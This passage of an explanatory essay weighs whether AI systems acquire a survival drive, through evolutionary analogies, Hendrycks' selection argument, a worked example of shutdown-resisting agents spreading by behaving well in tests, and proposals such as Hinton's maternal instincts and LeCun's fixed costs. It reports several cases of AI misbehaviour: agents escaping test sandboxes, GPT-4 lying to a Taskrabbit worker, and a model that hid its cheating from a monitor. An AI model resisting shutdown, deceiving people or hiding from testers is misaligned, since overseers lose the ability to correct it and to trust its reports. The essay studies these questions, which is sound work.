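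Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objected to an earlier version of this argument in 2023. He pointed out that evolution could affect the brain only through the genome, which holds too little information to specify the brain's connections. In his account, evolution mostly set the learning rules and what the brain finds rewarding, such as sweetness, and each person's brain then learned from experience. AI training adjusts the network's connections directly, so Pope thinks it is much more like learning within a person's lifetime than like evolution.

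Ice cream illustrates the difference between evolution and learning. Our distant ancestors never ate it, so natural selection could not change how they responded to it. A person who enjoys ice cream has eaten some, found it rewarding and learned to want more. This is an expected result of learning. A developer worried about how a model will behave in a new situation can add similar situations to its training, which evolution could not do.

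Defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that direct training also produces motives nobody intended. A child whose parents praise good marks might come to value knowledge, the praise or the marks themselves, and a child who values only the marks may cheat. The parents give the same praise in each case until cheating becomes possible. The simulated cheetah is an example that requires no guess about motives, since it slid along on its back for the same reward as running.

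Pope's objection weakens the prediction that trained AI systems will depart from their developers' intended goals as far as contraception departs from what natural selection favoured, but it doesn't show that they will have the intended goals. He may draw the line between evolution and learning too sharply. Natural selection gave mice a general ability to learn and a list of rewards, but it also shaped wiring that makes them run from an overhead shadow. If Pope's comparison is right, a model's response to shutdown depends mainly on its training text and the rewards it received, which developers can change and test.

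### Animals and ghosts

In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy compares language models with animals. Like Zador, he starts from newborns, such as a zebra that can run within minutes of birth because evolution prepared its brain in advance. Language models get their starting abilities from pretraining on human documents, which Karpathy considers a crude substitute for evolution. He therefore calls them "ghosts" of human writing, although he thinks further training could make them more like animals.

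In a later post in 2025, Karpathy listed self-preservation among the drives that evolution gave animals. An animal faces many different dangers, and failing to handle any one of them may kill it. But a language model's training continues even if it fails at a simple task, such as counting the letters in a word. Karpathy thinks this difference partly explains why models can be very good at some tasks and strangely bad at others.

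His contrast supports Zador and LeCun's claim that AI systems lack the evolutionary history that usually produces a survival instinct. But a system trained on human writing could still learn to protect itself by imitating people, as Russell fears.

### Competition among AI systems

The AI systems people use result from selection as well as training, because companies discard some models, keep others and copy their competitors' successful designs. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Boudry finds it strange that people who worry about AI taking over usually base their case on instrumental goals and ignore natural selection, which is known to produce selfish and aggressive creatures.

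The main exception is *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023). Hendrycks uses three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: the members of a population must differ, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. None of these conditions requires DNA, and Hendrycks applies them to web browsers, which change from one version to the next and gain or lose users. People abandoned Internet Explorer when it became slow and unreliable. Microsoft's replacement uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, its successful rival.

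AI agents meet these conditions too. Different companies adapt them for different purposes, developers build new ones from earlier code and data, and the most useful ones spread. Hendrycks then imagines two agents, one instructed never to break the law and the other instructed never to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options and will sometimes make more money, so competitors will be tempted to copy it.

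He calls such agents selfish in an evolutionary sense, meaning they behave in ways that spread their own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. A chatbot that pleads with users not to turn it off would count if the pleading makes people keep it. So would a system that takes over a person's job without understanding what a person is.

Selfishness in this sense need not include self-preservation. A worker bee dies when it stings an intruder, but the sting protects relatives that share its genes. Similarly, an AI model that allowed an improved version to replace it might spread its design more widely than one that resisted. Hendrycks relies on the instrumental argument to predict that many agents will preserve themselves. His evolutionary argument adds that companies may copy the agents that succeed.

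### The reply from dog breeding

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that it will therefore produce selfish systems. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, because dogs differ, puppies resemble their parents, and breeders choose which animals reproduce. Many breeders have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and many breeds are now docile.

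Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He uses a broad sense, which includes selective breeding, to show that natural selection applies to AI. He then predicts that AI will be selfish based on what happens in the wild, where nobody chooses which animals will breed. They point out that people decided what to build and release, and that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing for resources.

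Hendrycks anticipated this reply. He argues that people who appear to be in control often have little choice, because a company that rejects a more competitive system may lose to one that accepts it. If competition forces a developer to select an agent, Hendrycks sees no point in calling the selection artificial.

Both accounts fit a formula that Hendrycks cites, the Price equation. When copies are faithful, it is:

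change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of copies each agent leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more copies. Let z be 1 for an agent that resists being switched off and 0 for one that does not.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all agents resist. They finish slightly more work, so companies make 1.2 copies of each for every copy of the others. The average is 1.1 copies and the covariance is 0.05, so the share of resisters rises by 0.05 / 1.1, or about 4.5 percentage points, in one round. Now suppose that testers catch some of the resisters and scrap them before anyone can copy them:

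| Resisters that testers catch | Copies per resister | Share of resisters after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | 86% |
| 5% | 1.14 | 79% |
| One in six | 1.00 | 50% |
| 30% | 0.84 | 15% |

Hendrycks would be right about this population if testers caught fewer than one resister in six. Above that rate, Boudry and Friederich would be right. Customers and regulators could also change the result. If customers avoided agents that ignored instructions, resisting would no longer bring 20 per cent more copies, and even poor testing might be enough to stop resisters from spreading. The important question is therefore whether the people who choose AI systems end up favouring self-protection, whatever we call the process.

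Boudry and Friederich use aviation to show that competition can improve safety. Passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous, regulators set standards, and an accident can ruin a company. They concede that AI is harder to regulate because it has many more uses and its developers do not fully understand how it works. But they add that breeders changed plants and animals for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. They also warn that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, because an army could breed AI systems to kill, much as some people bred dogs to fight.

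### When control is imperfect

A breeder can remove a trait only after noticing it, so a selfish AI system might keep its selfishness by hiding it from testers. Boudry and Friederich consider this possibility, but they object that such a system would have to be selfish already, so its deception cannot explain how it became selfish.

This answer is too hasty, because hiding can begin without a plan. In the worked example, suppose that some resisters happen to behave well in test situations, so testers catch only 5 per cent of them. These resisters will spread while the more obvious ones disappear. If they start as one in every hundred agents and the rest do not resist, they will become the majority after about 35 rounds. Boudry and Friederich reply that developers would probably notice the change and respond, and that nobody has given a good reason to expect otherwise.

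Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Evolvable AI* (2026) that imperfect control of AI reproduction is a cause for worry. They distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which people control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection happens without human control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement of the paper, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, compares attempts to control AI reproduction with antibiotics. Unless the drug kills every bacterium, the resistant ones survive and multiply.

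They also think AI differs from livestock in an important way. Breeding cows for milk does not make them better at opening gates, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may also help a system to deceive people and escape control.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that testers can examine only what a complex system does, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a model behaves dangerously in one of every 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of missing this behaviour. Boudry answers that dog breeders also judged animals by their behaviour. But a breeder's mistake usually affects one dog or litter, whereas a company may run a model millions of times, with about ten dangerous failures per million tasks at that rate.

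All these writers agree that AI systems that copied themselves in the wild, varied and competed for computing power could evolve a survival drive. Boudry compares them to feral animals and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He disagrees with Müller and his co-authors about how near this danger is. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instruction, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. But copying alone is not enough for evolution. Most computer viruses make copies without useful variation, and a population has to pass on its differences over many generations before selection can shape it.

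In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. A reader who commented on Boudry's essay saw this as functional self-preservation, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them. This looks more like the pursuit of a task than an evolved instinct. The incident also shows that developers can lose control of where their agents operate, which could make an ecosystem scenario possible.

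Regulators would need a measure of how close a system is to that scenario. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that risk assessments cover a whole system of agents, including whether it can replicate, pass on differences and undergo selection. A model that scores well in an ordinary safety test might still be part of a system that does all three.

### Harari's claim at Davos

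At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari reached almost the opposite conclusion from Zador and LeCun. He said that four billion years of evolution have shown that anything that wants to survive learns to lie and manipulate. He added that the last four years have shown that "AI agents can acquire the will to survive", and that AI systems have already learned to lie.

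Quanta Magazine suggests that it is a skewed view of evolution to say that everything that wants to survive learns to lie. Cuckoos deceive other birds into raising their young, but plenty of organisms survive mainly by growing fast, hiding or cooperating. Even if the claim were true, a lie would not show that the liar wanted to survive, because people and machines can lie for many other reasons.

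In interviews in 2024, Harari gave his favourite example, in which GPT-4 hired a worker through the website Taskrabbit to solve a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. Harari did not mention that researchers had told the model to hire someone and had given it an account, a credit card and the name Mary Brown. They also helped it when it lost track of the task. The model invented the excuse itself, but the lie helped it complete an assigned task and did nothing to keep it running.

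The magazine concludes that current AI systems show no evidence of a will to survive. The shutdown experiments make that conclusion slightly less certain, but supporting Harari's claim would require evidence of a model that protects itself when no task, instruction or story gives it a reason to.

Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist whom the magazine interviewed, makes a point similar to Marshall's comparison with the rabbit. He thinks a system could care about survival only if it had a body that it needed to maintain and that could fail if it acted badly. He imagines a robot that loses its skills unless it practises them but overheats if it practises too much. Such a robot would have a reason to refuse a job or put it off. Di Paolo used to ask his students whether they really wanted an autonomous robot, because it might refuse to go if they tried to send it to Mars.

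## Proposals to give AI maternal instincts or fixed drives

Developers could try to build a particular motive into an AI system, as natural selection built the care of young into mammals. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, proposed this in August 2025 at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. Yann LeCun replied that he had been recommending a fuller version of the idea for years.

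### Hinton's AI mothers

Hinton accepts the instrumental argument for self-preservation. Egan's *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* quotes his prediction that smart agents will quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. He doubts that people can keep such agents submissive, because the agents could manipulate them as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets. The only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He therefore wants AI systems to have "maternal instincts", though he said it wasn't clear to him how to build such instincts.

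In an interview that Zhao (2025) published as *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, Hinton said that evolution made mothers unable to bear the sound of their baby crying, gave them hormones that affect their behaviour, and made them find it rewarding to be nice to the baby and genuinely care about it. An AI system that could change its own code might be able to delete such an instinct, but Hinton thinks it wouldn't want to, just as most mothers would refuse to have their maternal instincts turned off because they know the baby would suffer.

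This reply is plausible, but it applies equally to bad goals. Russell's coffee robot would also resist losing its goal of delivering coffee, because without that goal it would deliver less coffee. If developers built in a slightly wrong kind of care, such as one that put people's safety far above their freedom, the system would have the same reason to resist correction, so developers would have to get the instinct nearly right before the system became able to resist them.

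Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and the head of World Labs, told Egan that Hinton's framing was wrong and that AI should preserve human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who runs the AI alignment company Softmax, would rather build collaborative relationships between people and AI than instil human values. Li's concern about agency is justified. A baby can get its mother up at night, but she decides where it lives and what it eats, and in Hinton's future adults would remain in the baby's position. Hinton accepts this because he thinks AI will otherwise replace us.

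Hinton has continued to make this proposal. In August 2026, after AI agents had broken out of test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic, he said that developers must make AI systems "care about us more than they care about themselves", according to Egan in *Godfather of AI*. He thought this might be possible because people are still in control. In October, he used the comparison with a mother and baby again at the Starmus festival in Tenerife, as ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast' Unless Robots Are Taught* (2026) points out that nobody has demonstrated a reliable way to do it.

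### LeCun's fixed costs

The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* describes a more engineering-focused proposal, which LeCun made in a reply on LinkedIn. His AI systems could act only to achieve the goals people give them, within strict guardrails. The guardrails would include subservience to humans, empathy, and many simple rules such as "Don't run people over". LeCun called these guardrails the AI equivalent of instincts and drives.

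He had set out the design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), and LeCun (2023) presented it again in a set of lecture slides. A perception module estimates the state of the world, an actor proposes actions, and a world model predicts what each would lead to. A cost module then scores the predicted state s:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

In LeCun's design, the agent looks for the actions with the lowest total of two costs. Engineers write the intrinsic cost (IC), and training cannot change it. In a robot, it might rise when the battery runs low, a part overheats or something presses too hard on an arm. LeCun compares such signals to hunger and pain, and suggests that a sociable robot could also find human pain unpleasant. The second cost (TC) comes from a trainable critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic costs.

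LeCun (2024) describes systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he named language models as the kind that depend on fine-tuning. A kitchen robot illustrates the difference. It is holding a knife and is about to reach for a plate while someone stands beside it. With invented numbers, reaching now carries a penalty of 1 for time and 50 for the danger to the person, while waiting carries a penalty of 3 for time and none for danger, so the robot waits. It compares the penalties each time it acts, whereas a language model trained to be careful has only a learned tendency to wait.

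If the person is a small child whom the robot's perception module has missed, the danger cost is zero and the robot reaches. A fixed rule about battery charge needs only a gauge, but a fixed rule about people needs a way to recognise them, which has to be learned. Empathy also requires the system to work out what someone is feeling. Steven Byrnes objected in 2023 that LeCun's paper does not explain how to write an intrinsic cost that would make an AI care about people.

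The drives in the 2022 design are also not entirely fixed. The intrinsic cost is a weighted sum of separate terms, and another module, the configurator, adjusts the weights to suit the task. This makes sense for hunger, which an animal should ignore while escaping from a predator, but it is worrying for a guardrail, because the configurator could in principle reduce the guardrail's weight to nearly nothing unless engineers prevented it. Subservience and empathy can also conflict, for example when an owner orders a robot to hurt someone.

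In earlier posts quoted by Futurism, LeCun wrote that evolution gave people hardwired drives for dominance or submission. In October 2026, after leaving Meta and founding AMI Labs, he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that their sandboxes were badly designed. Better sandboxes would restrict agents through the surrounding program rather than give them instincts. Eleven days later in Seoul, he said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, as 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. This sounds like a softer position, although preventing a dangerous answer is a smaller task than guaranteeing that an agent acts safely.

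### Byrnes's two-part brain

Byrnes has a theory of how animals combine fixed drives with learned knowledge. He divides the brain into two parts. The "Learning Subsystem" makes up more than 90 per cent of its volume and includes the cortex, the hippocampus, the amygdala and the cerebellum. He thinks this part learns from scratch, so its outputs are random and useless early in life. The "Steering Subsystem", mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, contains the specific responses that evolved.

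The small part, the Steering Subsystem, trains the large part by sending it rewards and other signals. In Byrnes's deliberately oversimplified example, a squirrel and a person have similar learning machinery, but the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the person's rewards high social status, so they learn very different things. When one mistake would be fatal, it is useful that the Steering Subsystem can also act by itself, as in the mouse's escape circuit.

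This division would explain why mammals process visual input twice, in the superior colliculus and in the visual cortex. Byrnes argues that evolution could not have used the cortex as the mouse's hawk detector, because the rules that guide brain growth cannot specify connections to cells whose role is learned and varies between animals.

The differences between individuals may be smaller than this suggests. Most people recognise faces with roughly the same patch of cortex, so the location of a learned ability is partly predictable. But that patch contains many neurons, and a rule that specified its location would still not identify the few that respond to one's own child. Zador, who holds that most animal behaviour is innate, might also object to the figure of 90 per cent. Both views could be right, because a small innate part could produce most of a newborn animal's behaviour.

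Byrnes applies the theory to future AI systems that learn as he thinks brains do. Their developers would choose the rewards, so human-like kindness would appear only if somebody worked out how it operates in people and persuaded developers to include it. Intelligence does not require such kindness, since some highly capable people seem to lack the usual social instincts. Byrnes says that nobody knows how to implement the obvious alternative, a drive to do whatever a supervisor wants.

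### The fear of death

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, drew a broader conclusion in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). He imagines developers who want an AI to value trees. They might plan to count the trees in the AI's own picture of the world, but before training they cannot know which parts of the network will represent a tree. Turner argues that, for the same reason, the genome cannot specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes the thinker afraid.

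If Turner is right, the human survival instinct is mostly a set of inherited responses to things that sense organs can detect, such as pain, a sheer drop or too much carbon dioxide in the blood, rather than a drive to survive. Fear of a bad blood test result must then be learned, building on those responses. Turner thinks the same holds for many other values and biases.

The mechanism usually proposed for this is that a crude innate detector trains a better, learned one. Suppose an innate circuit raises an alarm of strength 1 whenever something small scuttles nearby. A separate group of cells, in a fixed place, receives signals from across the cortex and learns to predict the alarm. If each encounter with a spider closes 30 per cent of the gap between the prediction and the alarm, the prediction rises from 0 to 0.30, then 0.51, then 0.66. After enough encounters, a picture of a spider or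 the word "spider" produces alarm. The genome has to supply only the crude detector and the cells that learn, because learning finds the neurons that represent spiders.

A gosling's attachment to the first moving object it can follow probably works in a similar way. Part of what Hinton admires in mothers might too, because an innate circuit can detect the sound of crying. A mother who finds crying distressing will learn what comes before it, such as hunger or cold, and can act before it starts.

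Crude detectors also respond to the wrong things. LeCun notes that parental instincts lead people to nurture helpless or cute animals of other species, including some they might otherwise eat. A worse problem for an AI designer is that a system can stop hearing the crying without helping the baby. If it learned only to get silence, it might shut the nursery door, much as the simulated cheetah learned to slide on its back instead of running. Hinton wants a system that genuinely cares, and his list of sounds, hormones and rewards doesn't explain how mothers come to care.

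One of Byrnes's hypotheses about sympathy addresses this gap. When someone imagines a friend's pain, their own brain may briefly produce a faint version of the feeling. Feelings involve the Steering Subsystem, so an innate circuit could detect this faint feeling without locating the idea of the friend. He has treated this as an open research question.

### Where rewards come from

Natural selection depends on how many offspring survive, yet animals find food, warmth and company rewarding. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto used simulated agents to study why, in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). They separated fitness, which scores an agent's whole life, from reward, which the agent learns from at each step. A computer program then tried many reward functions. For each one, it let agents learn throughout their lives in a range of environments and recorded their fitness. The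 search was for

R* = the R that maximises E[F(h)]

where R is a reward function, h is the life history of an agent that learns from it, F is the fitness of that life, and E is the average over environments and chance events.

In one experiment, an agent moved around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Only eating counted towards fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty, and after drinking it had a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The best reward function rewarded eating, but it also gave the agent a higher reward for being hungry and not thirsty than for being hungry and thirsty, although thirst had no direct effect on fitness.

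A small reward for drinking helps because an untrained agent rewarded only for eating would seldom receive anything to learn from. If the food is eight steps from the water, an agent that goes straight from one to the other has a 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent, chance of arriving before it is thirsty. An untrained agent that wanders for 40 steps has a chance of about 1.5 per cent. The reward for drinking teaches it to drink first.

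Another experiment used boxes that the agent had to open to reach food. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward function in that version rewarded opening boxes as well as eating. Agents with this function spent their early lives opening empty boxes, which looks like play, and were already skilled at it when food appeared.

These results support part of Hinton's idea, because they show that rewarding something other than the final goal can be the best way to reach it. They also show how a drive can continue without serving its purpose. If food never appeared, the same reward would keep the agent opening empty boxes all its life. The search could favour box-opening only because it tested complete lives in which food arrived later. A developer cannot use this method with a superintelligent AI, because it would mean running thousands of complete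 futures and keeping the version that treated people best.

### Finding a concept in a trained network

Before training, AI developers face the difficulty that Turner describes. They cannot write a rule that refers to "the tree neuron", because they cannot know which neuron will come to respond to trees. If a network's middle layer has two neurons, one for trees and one for dogs, swapping them along with all their connections leaves every output the same. The task therefore favours neither arrangement, and the random starting weights determine which one develops. Ten such neurons have 3,628,800 equivalent arrangements, and a real network usually spreads a concept over many neurons.

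Once engineers have found a pattern such as Claude's "desperate" vector in a trained model, they can write an ordinary rule about it, for example one that alerts a person when the vector's activity rises above a threshold. Such a rule attaches a fixed response to a learned concept, which on Byrnes's account evolution could do only indirectly. Every copy of the model has the same weights, so the vector is in the same place in all of them.

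But the pattern may not be what its label suggests. Peiris, for example, proposed that the emotion vectors track situations. Further training can also change what a pattern responds to. The risk is greatest if the developer uses the detector as a reward, because the model may then learn only to satisfy the detector. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI saw a version of this in 2025 when they penalised a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning. Under strong enough pressure, the model stopped mentioning its plans but continued to cheat. Even after finding the pattern for a person's welfare, a developer still has to make the model act on it.

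### Training a character with words

Language makes it easier for developers to target a concept that a model has learned. A pretrained model has already connected the word "welfare" to whatever pattern represents it, so a developer can use the word without knowing where the pattern is. A genome has no comparable way to refer to what a brain has learned.

Current practice relies on this. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in 2022, developers write a list of principles in plain English. The model answers a difficult request, criticises its answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. The developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers using the principles, and its choices provide the reward for reinforcement learning. Developers also write or select examples of how the assistant should behave, such as the calm answers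 that Soligo and colleagues used to retrain Gemma.

A developer could use this method today to train something like Hinton's caring mother, by writing principles about putting people's interests first. The model's training data would already include a great deal of writing about mothers. The resulting care would still differ from Hinton's instinct and LeCun's intrinsic cost, because it would be stored in the same weights as everything else the model learned, and no part of it would be fixed. LeCun has long objected that training covers only a tiny share of the prompts a language model might receive, so good behaviour in training cannot guarantee good behaviour elsewhere.

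Later training can also undo a trained character by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans, even in conversations unrelated to code. Such training would not change LeCun's intrinsic cost, but it might change the learned parts that the cost relies on to detect whether a person is in danger.
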